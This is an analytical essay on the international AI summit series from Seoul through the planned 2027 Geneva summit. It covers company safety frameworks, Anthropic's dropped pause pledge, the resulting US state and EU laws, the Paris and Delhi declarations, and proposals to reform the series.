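The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade the companies for its July 2026 index. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, received the same D- as Alibaba, which had not. Mistral had signed and DeepSeek had not, and both failed. Signing seems to have made little difference among companies without a published framework.

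It is harder to know whether the published frameworks change what companies do. Anthropic and Meta reported that most of the measures in their frameworks were in operation, but the institute could not independently verify companies' claims. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score indicates.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

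Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The original wording was slightly less firm than its reputation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind.

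Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world safe. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Future of Life Institute describes what remains as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

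Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports, external review of those reports and recommendations for the whole industry. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It has since revised the policy several times, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the current one.

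Anthropic's reasoning is the prisoner's dilemma again, with companies in place of states. It has some force, because if the most cautious developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will still build the dangerous models. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Promising in advance is useful largely because it limits what a company can do later, when stopping has become expensive.

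*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, people were mistaken to think Anthropic had bound itself, and the company did not hide that it could drop the commitments. But governments could then never have relied on the pledge.

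Anthropic may also have broken its Seoul commitment. It published its reasons for changing its approach, as the commitments require, but paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic therefore complies only if a signatory may exempt itself from that paragraph by revising its approach.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. When restraint depends on rivals, every company can cite another as its reason to continue. A conditional promise also needs verification, which the frameworks do not provide. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both supported an option to slow or pause development, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms.

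### From promises to law

There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises at the time of the summit. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked whether the government would make commitments mandatory, the responsible ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

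The reply to the critics is that voluntary commitments created a norm, which legislators then made binding. Velasco and colleagues had already pointed to the European code of practice as an example, and there is now more evidence for their view:

- In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.
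- California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Under both laws the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

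The laws closely resemble the Seoul text, especially in the first two cases. This does not prove that the summit caused them, because METR and Anthropic had already developed the idea. The summit turned a practice of a few companies into something governments could expect from all developers. By the time legislators acted, they could point to a dozen published frameworks, so developers could not easily claim that writing one was impossible.

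The laws also go further than the promises in some respects. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California now requires it to report such incidents. Mistral has signed the European code, so it must give regulators a framework even though it has not published the one it promised in Seoul. Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

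The promise to stop has fared worse. California requires companies to describe their thresholds but lets them set those thresholds themselves. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework. A $1 million fine is also small for a company that spends hundreds of millions developing a model. The fine may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European laws, so California may never have been able to enforce the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February.

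## Paris, 2025: a wider agenda and two refusals to sign

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The hosts dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. About 150 people had attended the Bletchley Park summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance attends AI Action Summit*.

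The new name suited President Emmanuel Macron's aims. He hoped to cover AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and to attract investment to Europe, according to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The participants wrote in their final statement that they had "launched concrete actions". The organisers probably chose the word "action" because they wanted projects and money to announce, whereas the earlier summits had mostly produced texts about risk.

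The programme had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not a separate theme and presumably came under trust, since the final statement puts "Trust and Safety" together.

### The money and the new bodies

The day before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. A day later, 70 European companies pledged to spend €150 billion on AI research and development, as part of a new EU AI Champions Initiative that also included public money. These sums were promises, and the companies might have spent some of the money anyway, but they were still far larger than the £100 million of public money that Sunak had put into his safety taskforce.

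Governments and international organisations also announced several new bodies:

- A Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator would help countries with data, computing power, training and openly available tools. Its founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.
- The International Energy Agency would run an observatory on energy, AI and data centres, starting on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*.
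- A coalition for environmentally sustainable AI would bring companies and others together under the leadership of France, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Environment Programme, as UNEP announced.
- A network of observatories would study how AI affects jobs.

A country without a frontier AI company could benefit from each of these. None of them is tasked with studying misuse or loss of control, so work on those risks still depended on what the earlier summits had started, mainly the testing institutes and Bengio's report.

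### What the statement contains

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out its signatories' six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without too much market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and more coordination between governments. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

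The paragraph on safety has three sentences. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on advancing trust and safety. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation, and to continue work on transparency.

The signatories promised nothing else on safety. Their statement does not contain the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", or any reference to biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It includes none of the shared thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped for, and no plan to set any. The signatories also did not mention the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published only weeks before.

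The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that its secretariat sent to delegations on 7 February, has a safety paragraph identical to the final one. These omissions were therefore not a last-minute concession to the Americans, and if anyone removed stronger language, they did so before the draft was sent.

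The passage on governance did change. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they only take note of discussions in other forums. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the mapping group, published their own *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They explain that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had spent seven months on the mapping. Some governments were presumably unwilling to endorse the mapping, though the two versions do not show which.

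### How many countries signed

Published counts of the signatories range from 57 countries to 61. The early list attached to the AI Action Summit's text has 58 country entries but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57 countries. It also includes 15 organisations, among them the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia and includes Estonia once, which makes 58 countries, including the Vatican. The European Union and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60 signatories.

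AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) took its higher figure from the Élysée, the French president's office. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée said on the day that more countries might still sign, so three may have joined late. Fifty-eight is the safer number because each of the 58 signatories is named.

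China and India signed, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, and Britain, which founded the summit series, did not.

### Vance's case against heavy regulation

JD Vance, the US vice president, opened his speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard", and he wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and to help workers rather than replace them. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

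Vance gave several reasons for keeping regulation light. He attributed America's lead to rules that let developers experiment. He said that European privacy law costs small firms so much that some block European users. He also said that those who ask for the most aggressive regulation often already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom a safety rule would benefit.

A rule may indeed protect big companies from competition, even if nobody intended that, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. But the effect depends on whom the rule covers. The Seoul commitments and California's later law apply to the makers of frontier models, so they hardly threaten the "grad students" whom Vance wanted to protect. His two European examples, the privacy law and the Digital Services Act on online content, are also not laws about dangerous AI capabilities.

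Vance barely discussed the severe risks and did not argue that they are small. Near the end, he said only that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. That description is fair, but Vance gave no estimate of the danger, which a case against precaution needs.

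The speech did make the American position clear to other governments. Vance expected holding back to do the most harm, so he had little reason to want joint restraint. He claimed leadership in the structural sense, saying the United States had everything from chip design to applications and would ensure that the most powerful systems were built there. He invited other countries to become partners in using American technology and warned them against deals with authoritarian regimes, but he proposed no joint work on safety.

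### Why the United States did not sign

Vance never mentioned the statement in his speech, and the United States declined to say why it had not signed, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. Accounts of its motives are therefore second-hand. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best* mentions reports that the Americans disliked words such as "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". Torchio writes that they objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN.

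Most of the reported American objections fit the text of the statement. It contains all four words, has sustainability in its title, and commits its signatories to two UN processes. But existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, appears in neither the final statement nor the draft of 7 February, so either the Americans objected to an earlier version or the report is wrong. Either way, their reason for refusing to sign was not that the statement was too strict about catastrophic risk.

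Vance's complaint about regulation does not fit the text well either. The signatories did not call for any new law, and they affirmed that each country must have ownership of its own strategy. They shared his concern about dominant companies, since avoiding market concentration was one of their priorities. They disagreed more sharply over disinformation. Vance attacked European rules against "so-called misinformation", which was the one specific risk the signatories promised to keep addressing. This may have mattered to the Americans, though nobody reported it as their reason. The Trump administration later opposed global rules on AI more openly.

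### Why Britain did not sign

A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain did not sign because the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. He said the decision was about the national interest and denied that Britain was following the United States, as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reported.

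Both complaints are accurate. On governance, the signatories list existing initiatives and hope to avoid duplication, but do not say which body should do what. Removing the mapping had made the text even vaguer. On security, a note limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The Bletchley declaration, which Britain accepted, also left out military AI, but it expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, neither of which the Paris statement mentions.

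These complaints may not explain the refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The text required almost nothing of its signatories, so Britain had little to lose by signing. Britain also signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce, so it had no general objection to the French agenda.

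Parliament tried to find out more. Vallance (2025) repeated the two complaints in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer from 26 February. On 7 March, Clark (2025) added in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain had "worked hard" on the text but could not reach agreement on all of it. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted France to remove, and Lord Vallance offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a different peer with nearly the same sentence the government had used on the day.

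*UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) mentions speculation that Britain mainly wanted to side with Washington. The government's denial does not settle the matter, and Britain could have both objected to the text and wanted to side with Washington. A government that disliked the text a little may have found refusing much easier once the Americans had refused. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the decision might have been more about sending signals to the market and trade partners than about a major change in policy. But Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon afterwards, which is at least consistent with the reason it gave.

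The Law Gazette noted that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". That seems right. If reports of the American objections are accurate, the US government wanted some of the content removed, while the British government complained that there was too little, so a text that satisfied one could easily have lost the other's support.

### Did Paris abandon the purpose of the series?

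Torchio thinks it largely did. The final text contained no substantial commitments on safety, even though governments now had Bengio's full report, and two leading AI nations still refused to sign it. In *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), the NPR presenter introducing the report said the summit series was "becoming less and less about safety". Vance's speech was the most visible sign of this, but France, the host, had contributed too. Macron and Vance disagreed about regulation, but both saw AI as above all an opportunity, so nobody with much influence over the agenda was pushing for frontier safety.

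Others, including the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the declaration's shift away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of Bletchley, with its focus on existential threats. The three still considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. Their view is close to that of critics who found Bletchley's agenda too narrow. Kenya or Morocco has more reason to send a minister to a meeting about access to computing power than to one about models that only a few foreign companies can build. The summits are also more likely to survive a host or a great power losing interest if such countries find them useful.

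The list of signatories gives this argument some support, though less than the total suggests. Thirty-six of the 58 countries were not among the 28 that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit, but 21 of those 36 are members of the European Union, which had endorsed it as a bloc. The other 15 include Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Thailand, as well as New Zealand, which had already joined the Declaration in 2024. The number of African signatories rose from three to seven. However, the United Kingdom, which founded the series, and the United States did not sign the main text, and the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which had both been at Bletchley, are not on the Paris list.

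More importantly, broadening the series was a reasonable choice, but it did not require limiting the statement's coverage of safety to three sentences. The statement also covered energy, jobs and linguistic diversity, and a paragraph on misuse and loss of control would not have displaced any of these topics. China had already accepted such language in 2023.

Because those sentences say so little, people who care about safety also have a reason to welcome the refusals. If everybody had signed, ministers could more easily have presented the statement as progress on the dangers discussed at Bletchley, even though it contained no commitment on them. This argument is stronger for Britain, which complained publicly about what was missing, than for the United States. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, took the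 opposite view of Britain's decision.

Whether Britain's refusal to sign did any good depends on what it proposed instead. It had a strong case for asking France to restore the Bletchley language on cybersecurity and biotechnology. None of the ministers' answers between February and July mentions such a request.

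## New Delhi, 2026, and the plans for Geneva, 2027

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in New Delhi over five days from 16 February 2026. The Indian government called it the AI Impact Summit and built the programme around access to AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told reporters that everyone had accepted India's aim of spreading AI resources so that the technology "can reach everyone in society", according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

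India also promoted middle powers as a third source of influence on AI, as *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes in a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It sought investment too, and Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The largest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates and cover much longer periods, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035.

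The organisers recorded 600,000 participants in Delhi, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. But Delhi was the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation, and the total probably includes visitors to the AI exhibition held alongside it. The figure is good evidence of public interest in India, but not of how many people influenced the outcome.

### What the declaration contains

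The full text, as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven pillars, which the organisers called chakras. Each comes with at least one voluntary project or document:

- **Access to AI resources:** a charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely.
- **Growth and social good:** a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy.
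- **Security and trust:** a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practices, called the Trusted AI Commons.
- **Science:** a network of research institutions that would pool their AI capabilities.
- **Social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging knowledge about what works.
- **Skills:** principles for retraining workers and a guide to developing a workforce.
- **Efficiency:** principles for AI that uses less energy and a guide to resilient infrastructure.

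The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. In most cases the signatories only "take note" of a project, and none of them promised money, chips or data.

The declaration barely addresses frontier risk. The signatories agreed that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better, and they recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear. The declaration also does not mention the three earlier summits or Bengio's scientific report, although the report's second full edition had come out that month. Nor does it mention ethical safeguards or transparency, although Nolan's summary of it includes both.

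### Who signed, and what made it possible

The embassy lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. Late signatures probably explain the differences.

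The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, only Nigeria and Turkey did not endorse this one. Twelve African countries signed, up from seven in Paris.

This was the first summit text since Bletchley that both Washington and Beijing accepted. China had signed neither text in Seoul, and the United States had refused to sign in Paris. The wording probably helped. In Paris, the Americans had reportedly objected to the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", and to mentions of existential risk and the UN. The Delhi text omits all of these except "open", which appears only in "open-source", though it keeps a sentence on AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources.

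India settled this wording early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that its secretariat circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. The organisers still published the declaration a day later than many had expected, so the delay was more likely about who would sign than about the wording.

The United States signed the declaration without changing its policy. In his Delhi speech, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it contains no oversight provisions.

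Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had cited global governance and national security as its reasons for not signing the Paris statement, yet the Delhi declaration is vaguer than that statement on governance and does not mention national security. Either the government had lowered its standards or those objections were not the whole reason for its refusal. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which strengthens the suspicion that it was following Washington, though two cases are weak evidence.

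### The companies' two promises

The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Indian companies and leading frontier developers endorsed. The companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* adds that organisations and governments would build the test data together, but each could choose its own tools and methods.

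Both promises could be useful. Only the companies know in detail what people do with their models, and economists badly need that information. Testing in more languages might also reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages, although the published wording is about effectiveness, not safety.

But neither promise requires a company to assess severe risks or hold back a model, as the Seoul commitments did. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people had discussed loss of control, child safety and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. His organisation campaigns on such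 risks, but the declaration and the commitments support his account.

### Is access to AI a governance question?

The case for India's agenda is that a country cannot govern AI without the means to run it. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. A government that rents its AI from abroad may be unable to inspect the system, and the supplier can withdraw it. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued in Delhi that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He would benefit if governments agreed, because he sells an alternative to American models. Bengio, who sells no such alternative, also said that countries should prepare a "Plan B" if they cannot trust their partners.

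I think the best version of this argument also concerns safety.

A regulator needs computing power and trained staff to test a model, and many governments have neither. But wider access to AI does not make any frontier model less dangerous, and releasing a model's weights, one of the cheapest ways to provide access, also gives up control over misuse. India could have covered both access and the dangers of frontier models at the summit.

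The declaration is also weak by India's own standard, because the countries that have the computing power did not promise to share any. Kratsios instead offered what he called "sovereign AI capability", in which countries would base their systems on American technology and build their own capabilities on top. That would leave the off switch largely in American hands, which Mensch did not want. India moved closer to the United States during the summit by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains.

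### Who had a say in Delhi

Alanoca and Okolo accuse the summit of "corporate capture", meaning that companies had taken control of an event meant to serve the public. They rely partly on Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House office that Kratsios now directs. Nelson welcomed the open admission but noted that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She also objected that the organisers had excluded civil society groups from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

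The journalist Karen Hao, who was on the same panel, warned that companies were deciding what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean. Alanoca and Okolo also cite a study by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which found that the agenda left little room for questions about accountability and the distribution of power.

By contrast, the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), a report of a workshop on the next summit, credits Delhi with including organisations from developing countries in a way that earlier summits had not. Both accounts can be true, since a group can attend a summit and still have no part in the main discussions.

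The evidence of exclusion is fairly strong. Capture is a bigger claim, because it implies that companies determined the result. The companies' two commitments were mild, which fits that claim, but the governments' declaration was just as mild, and the Trump administration had its own reasons for avoiding rules.

### A series without staff

India could change the summit this much because nobody else has authority over the series, which has no treaty, formal membership or permanent staff. Each host chooses the guests, sets the agenda and leads the drafting of the final text. Velasco and colleagues think this freedom helped the early summits, because heads of government have a reason to put effort into an event they can shape. Negotiators can then use the event's publicity to get promises from others.

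The Seoul commitments show both sides of this arrangement. South Korea and Britain could approach companies directly, and they obtained 16 signatures only six months after Bletchley. But France was the host when the safety frameworks were due, and its final statement only "noted" the commitments. A civil society group checked compliance instead and found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Delhi declaration does not mention the commitments, and outsiders are still keeping the records. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promises to track past and future summit commitments.

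The wider agenda is the other example. Because France and India could redesign the summit, they attracted governments that had little reason to attend a meeting about frontier models. The number of countries signing the main declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 87 in Delhi. But the ministers in Seoul had hoped to present proposals in Paris on thresholds for severe risk, and that plan disappeared when the host changed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, criticised the leaked Paris text for making "only the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims", and the later Delhi text did not allude to them at all.

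### Should the series have a narrower purpose?

Before Paris, Velasco had argued that the series was losing its identity. Ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN meetings to attend, so she expected them to stop coming to a summit that offered nothing different. She also predicted that those who did come would spread their attention over too many subjects, that hosts would find it harder to build on each other's work, and that promises would pile up until nobody could keep track of them.

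She proposed that the series focus on advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real role, and align its agenda with the work of the AI safety institutes. Governments would agree on goals for three to five years, and joint working groups would continue from one summit to the next. The summits could then help the institutes agree on common tests, share data and prepare a joint response to emerging risks.

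Her prediction about attendance has not yet come true. Delhi had the broadest agenda of any of the summits and still drew heads of state and the leaders of the largest AI companies. Investment and publicity seem to be reason enough to attend. But she was right about the loss of continuity, which is the stronger part of her case.

Her plan also poses a problem with China, which does not belong to the international network of safety institutes. Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded. Narrowing the summits' purpose would be worth much less if China, one of the two countries that matter most, stopped taking part as a result.

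### The Oxford proposals

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed plan for reform on 3 February 2025. The group included Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, as well as Bengio, several Chinese scholars and two Google DeepMind employees. They did not all agree with every recommendation.

The two proposed groups are called Track 1 and Track 2, but these names don't refer to official and unofficial talks, as they do in diplomacy. "Frontier track" and "open track" would be clearer.

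| | Current practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The host decides | A frontier track for leading AI countries and companies, and an open track for a wider group |
| Hosts | No fixed procedure | Regions take turns, and frontier-track countries in each region bid two years ahead |
| Agenda | The host decides | Frontier-track members keep a multi-year plan, and the host sets the open track's agenda |
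| Staff | The host's officials | A small core team stays on from summit to summit and works with the host's officials |
| Between summits | No regular meetings | Technical and ministerial meetings of the frontier track |

The frontier track would cover the safety and governance of the most capable systems, and governments would put most of their effort into its declarations. Companies would take part, perhaps only as observers. The open track would cover how AI can serve the public, much as the Paris and Delhi summits did. A host could therefore pursue its own interests without displacing the work on frontier risk.

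The paper considers a fully independent secretariat, which would be best at tracking promises but expensive and slow to negotiate. Any organisation that housed it might also deter some countries. China, for example, is not a member of the OECD. The paper favours a small team that could grow later.

The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate agendas through what diplomats call a troika. Each host would keep the final say over what its own summit produced. The technical meetings would review the latest scientific report and check progress on earlier promises. If these meetings had existed in 2025, governments could have used them within months of the missed deadline to ask the companies without a safety framework to explain themselves.

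In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues published an update, *One Year Later*. By then governments had named hosts up to 2028, but the series still depended on informal arrangements, temporary staff and agendas set by the host. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, so that larger summits would not crowd out work on frontier AI.

### Would two tracks exclude most of the world?

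The 2025 plan provisionally lists 16 members for the frontier track: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. No African or Latin American country is on the list. Of the 87 countries that endorsed the Delhi declaration, 50 would have neither their own seat nor representation through the EU. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all attended the Bletchley summit but would not be members.

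Velasco and colleagues recognise that people may see such a group as a few rich countries deciding for everyone else. They answer that a small group can reach agreements that a large one cannot, and that poorer countries already have a voice in global institutions. The UN's dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, for instance, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

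This answer works best when the aim is restraint by the developers of frontier models. The countries where those developers are based have to agree, and including fifty more governments would mostly slow the negotiations. But that argument supports a much smaller group than 16. Spain and Australia do not have leading frontier developers, and their claim to a seat based on capability is not obviously better than Brazil's. The proposed criteria also include expert talent and regulation, and such criteria tend to favour rich countries.

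The answer is weaker for questions about who bears the risk. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Kenya as much as Canada. Even with a seat in the open track, Kenya would have no vote on how much of that danger is acceptable.

The hosting rules make the exclusion worse. Regions are supposed to take turns, but only frontier-track members may bid, so under the provisional list no country in Africa or Latin America could host. Switzerland is not on the list either, so under these rules it could not have hosted the next summit.

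Some of these problems are easy to fix. The African Union could have a seat, as the EU does, any country could be allowed to host, and the frontier track could publish its drafts for the others to comment on before adopting them. With changes like these, two tracks would be better than the present arrangement, in which 87 countries can sign a declaration without discussing frontier risk in it. It is harder to know whether the United States and China would join a frontier track and negotiate seriously. Velasco and colleagues concede that political will matters more than any particular design, and Kratsios showed little sign of it in his speech.

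### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities: using AI to drive prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". NDTV reported that the summit will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN technology event.

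The Swiss plans have already changed once. In Delhi, President Guy Parmelin said the Geneva summit would focus on international law and common global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Neither of the current priorities includes any reference to law. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants only minimal regulation to avoid holding back innovation. He also hopes to show AI companies that Switzerland is an attractive place to work, as cash reported in *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*.

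The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the Geneva summit and has said that sponsors must have no influence over its strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This rule partly addresses the complaints about Delhi, but companies can still gain influence without sponsoring the summit.

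Fabiola Gianotti, director-general of CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. She will help to define its themes, persuade senior figures to take part and encourage new initiatives. She has long experience of getting governments to fund shared science, which is useful for the summit.

Switzerland wants to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state and government. Rösti thinks this will make the discussions more concrete. Ministers probably know the subject better, but Velasco and colleagues credit national leaders' involvement with producing some of the series' early commitments.

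Civil society groups have asked for more practical changes. The Global Network Initiative reported that participants at a workshop with Swiss officials in May 2026 wanted money for travel, help with visas and a formal role in setting the agenda. They also proposed a public register listing each commitment, who is responsible for it and when it is due, with a review between summits. A register would cost little and would not need a treaty, so it may be the easiest of these reforms to achieve. The officials said they were considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work.

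The strongest pressure to return to frontier risk has come from the Swiss parliament. In a motion, members of all six parliamentary groups have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, with more resources and verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, wants independent testing of models and an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. He wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* on 25 November that the government now recommends accepting the motion. The motion would not bind other countries, but it would give Swiss negotiators a reason to ask for more than the Delhi summit did.

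The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). Switzerland is also inviting the earlier hosts, which brings the series a little closer to the proposed troika. Rösti wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments would develop further in the Emirates, as Blick reported in *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*. The ministers in Seoul made a similar plan for Paris, but France, unlike the Emirates, had not co-chaired the preceding summit.

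## The United Nations: a dialogue of all states, a scientific panel and the Bridgetown summit

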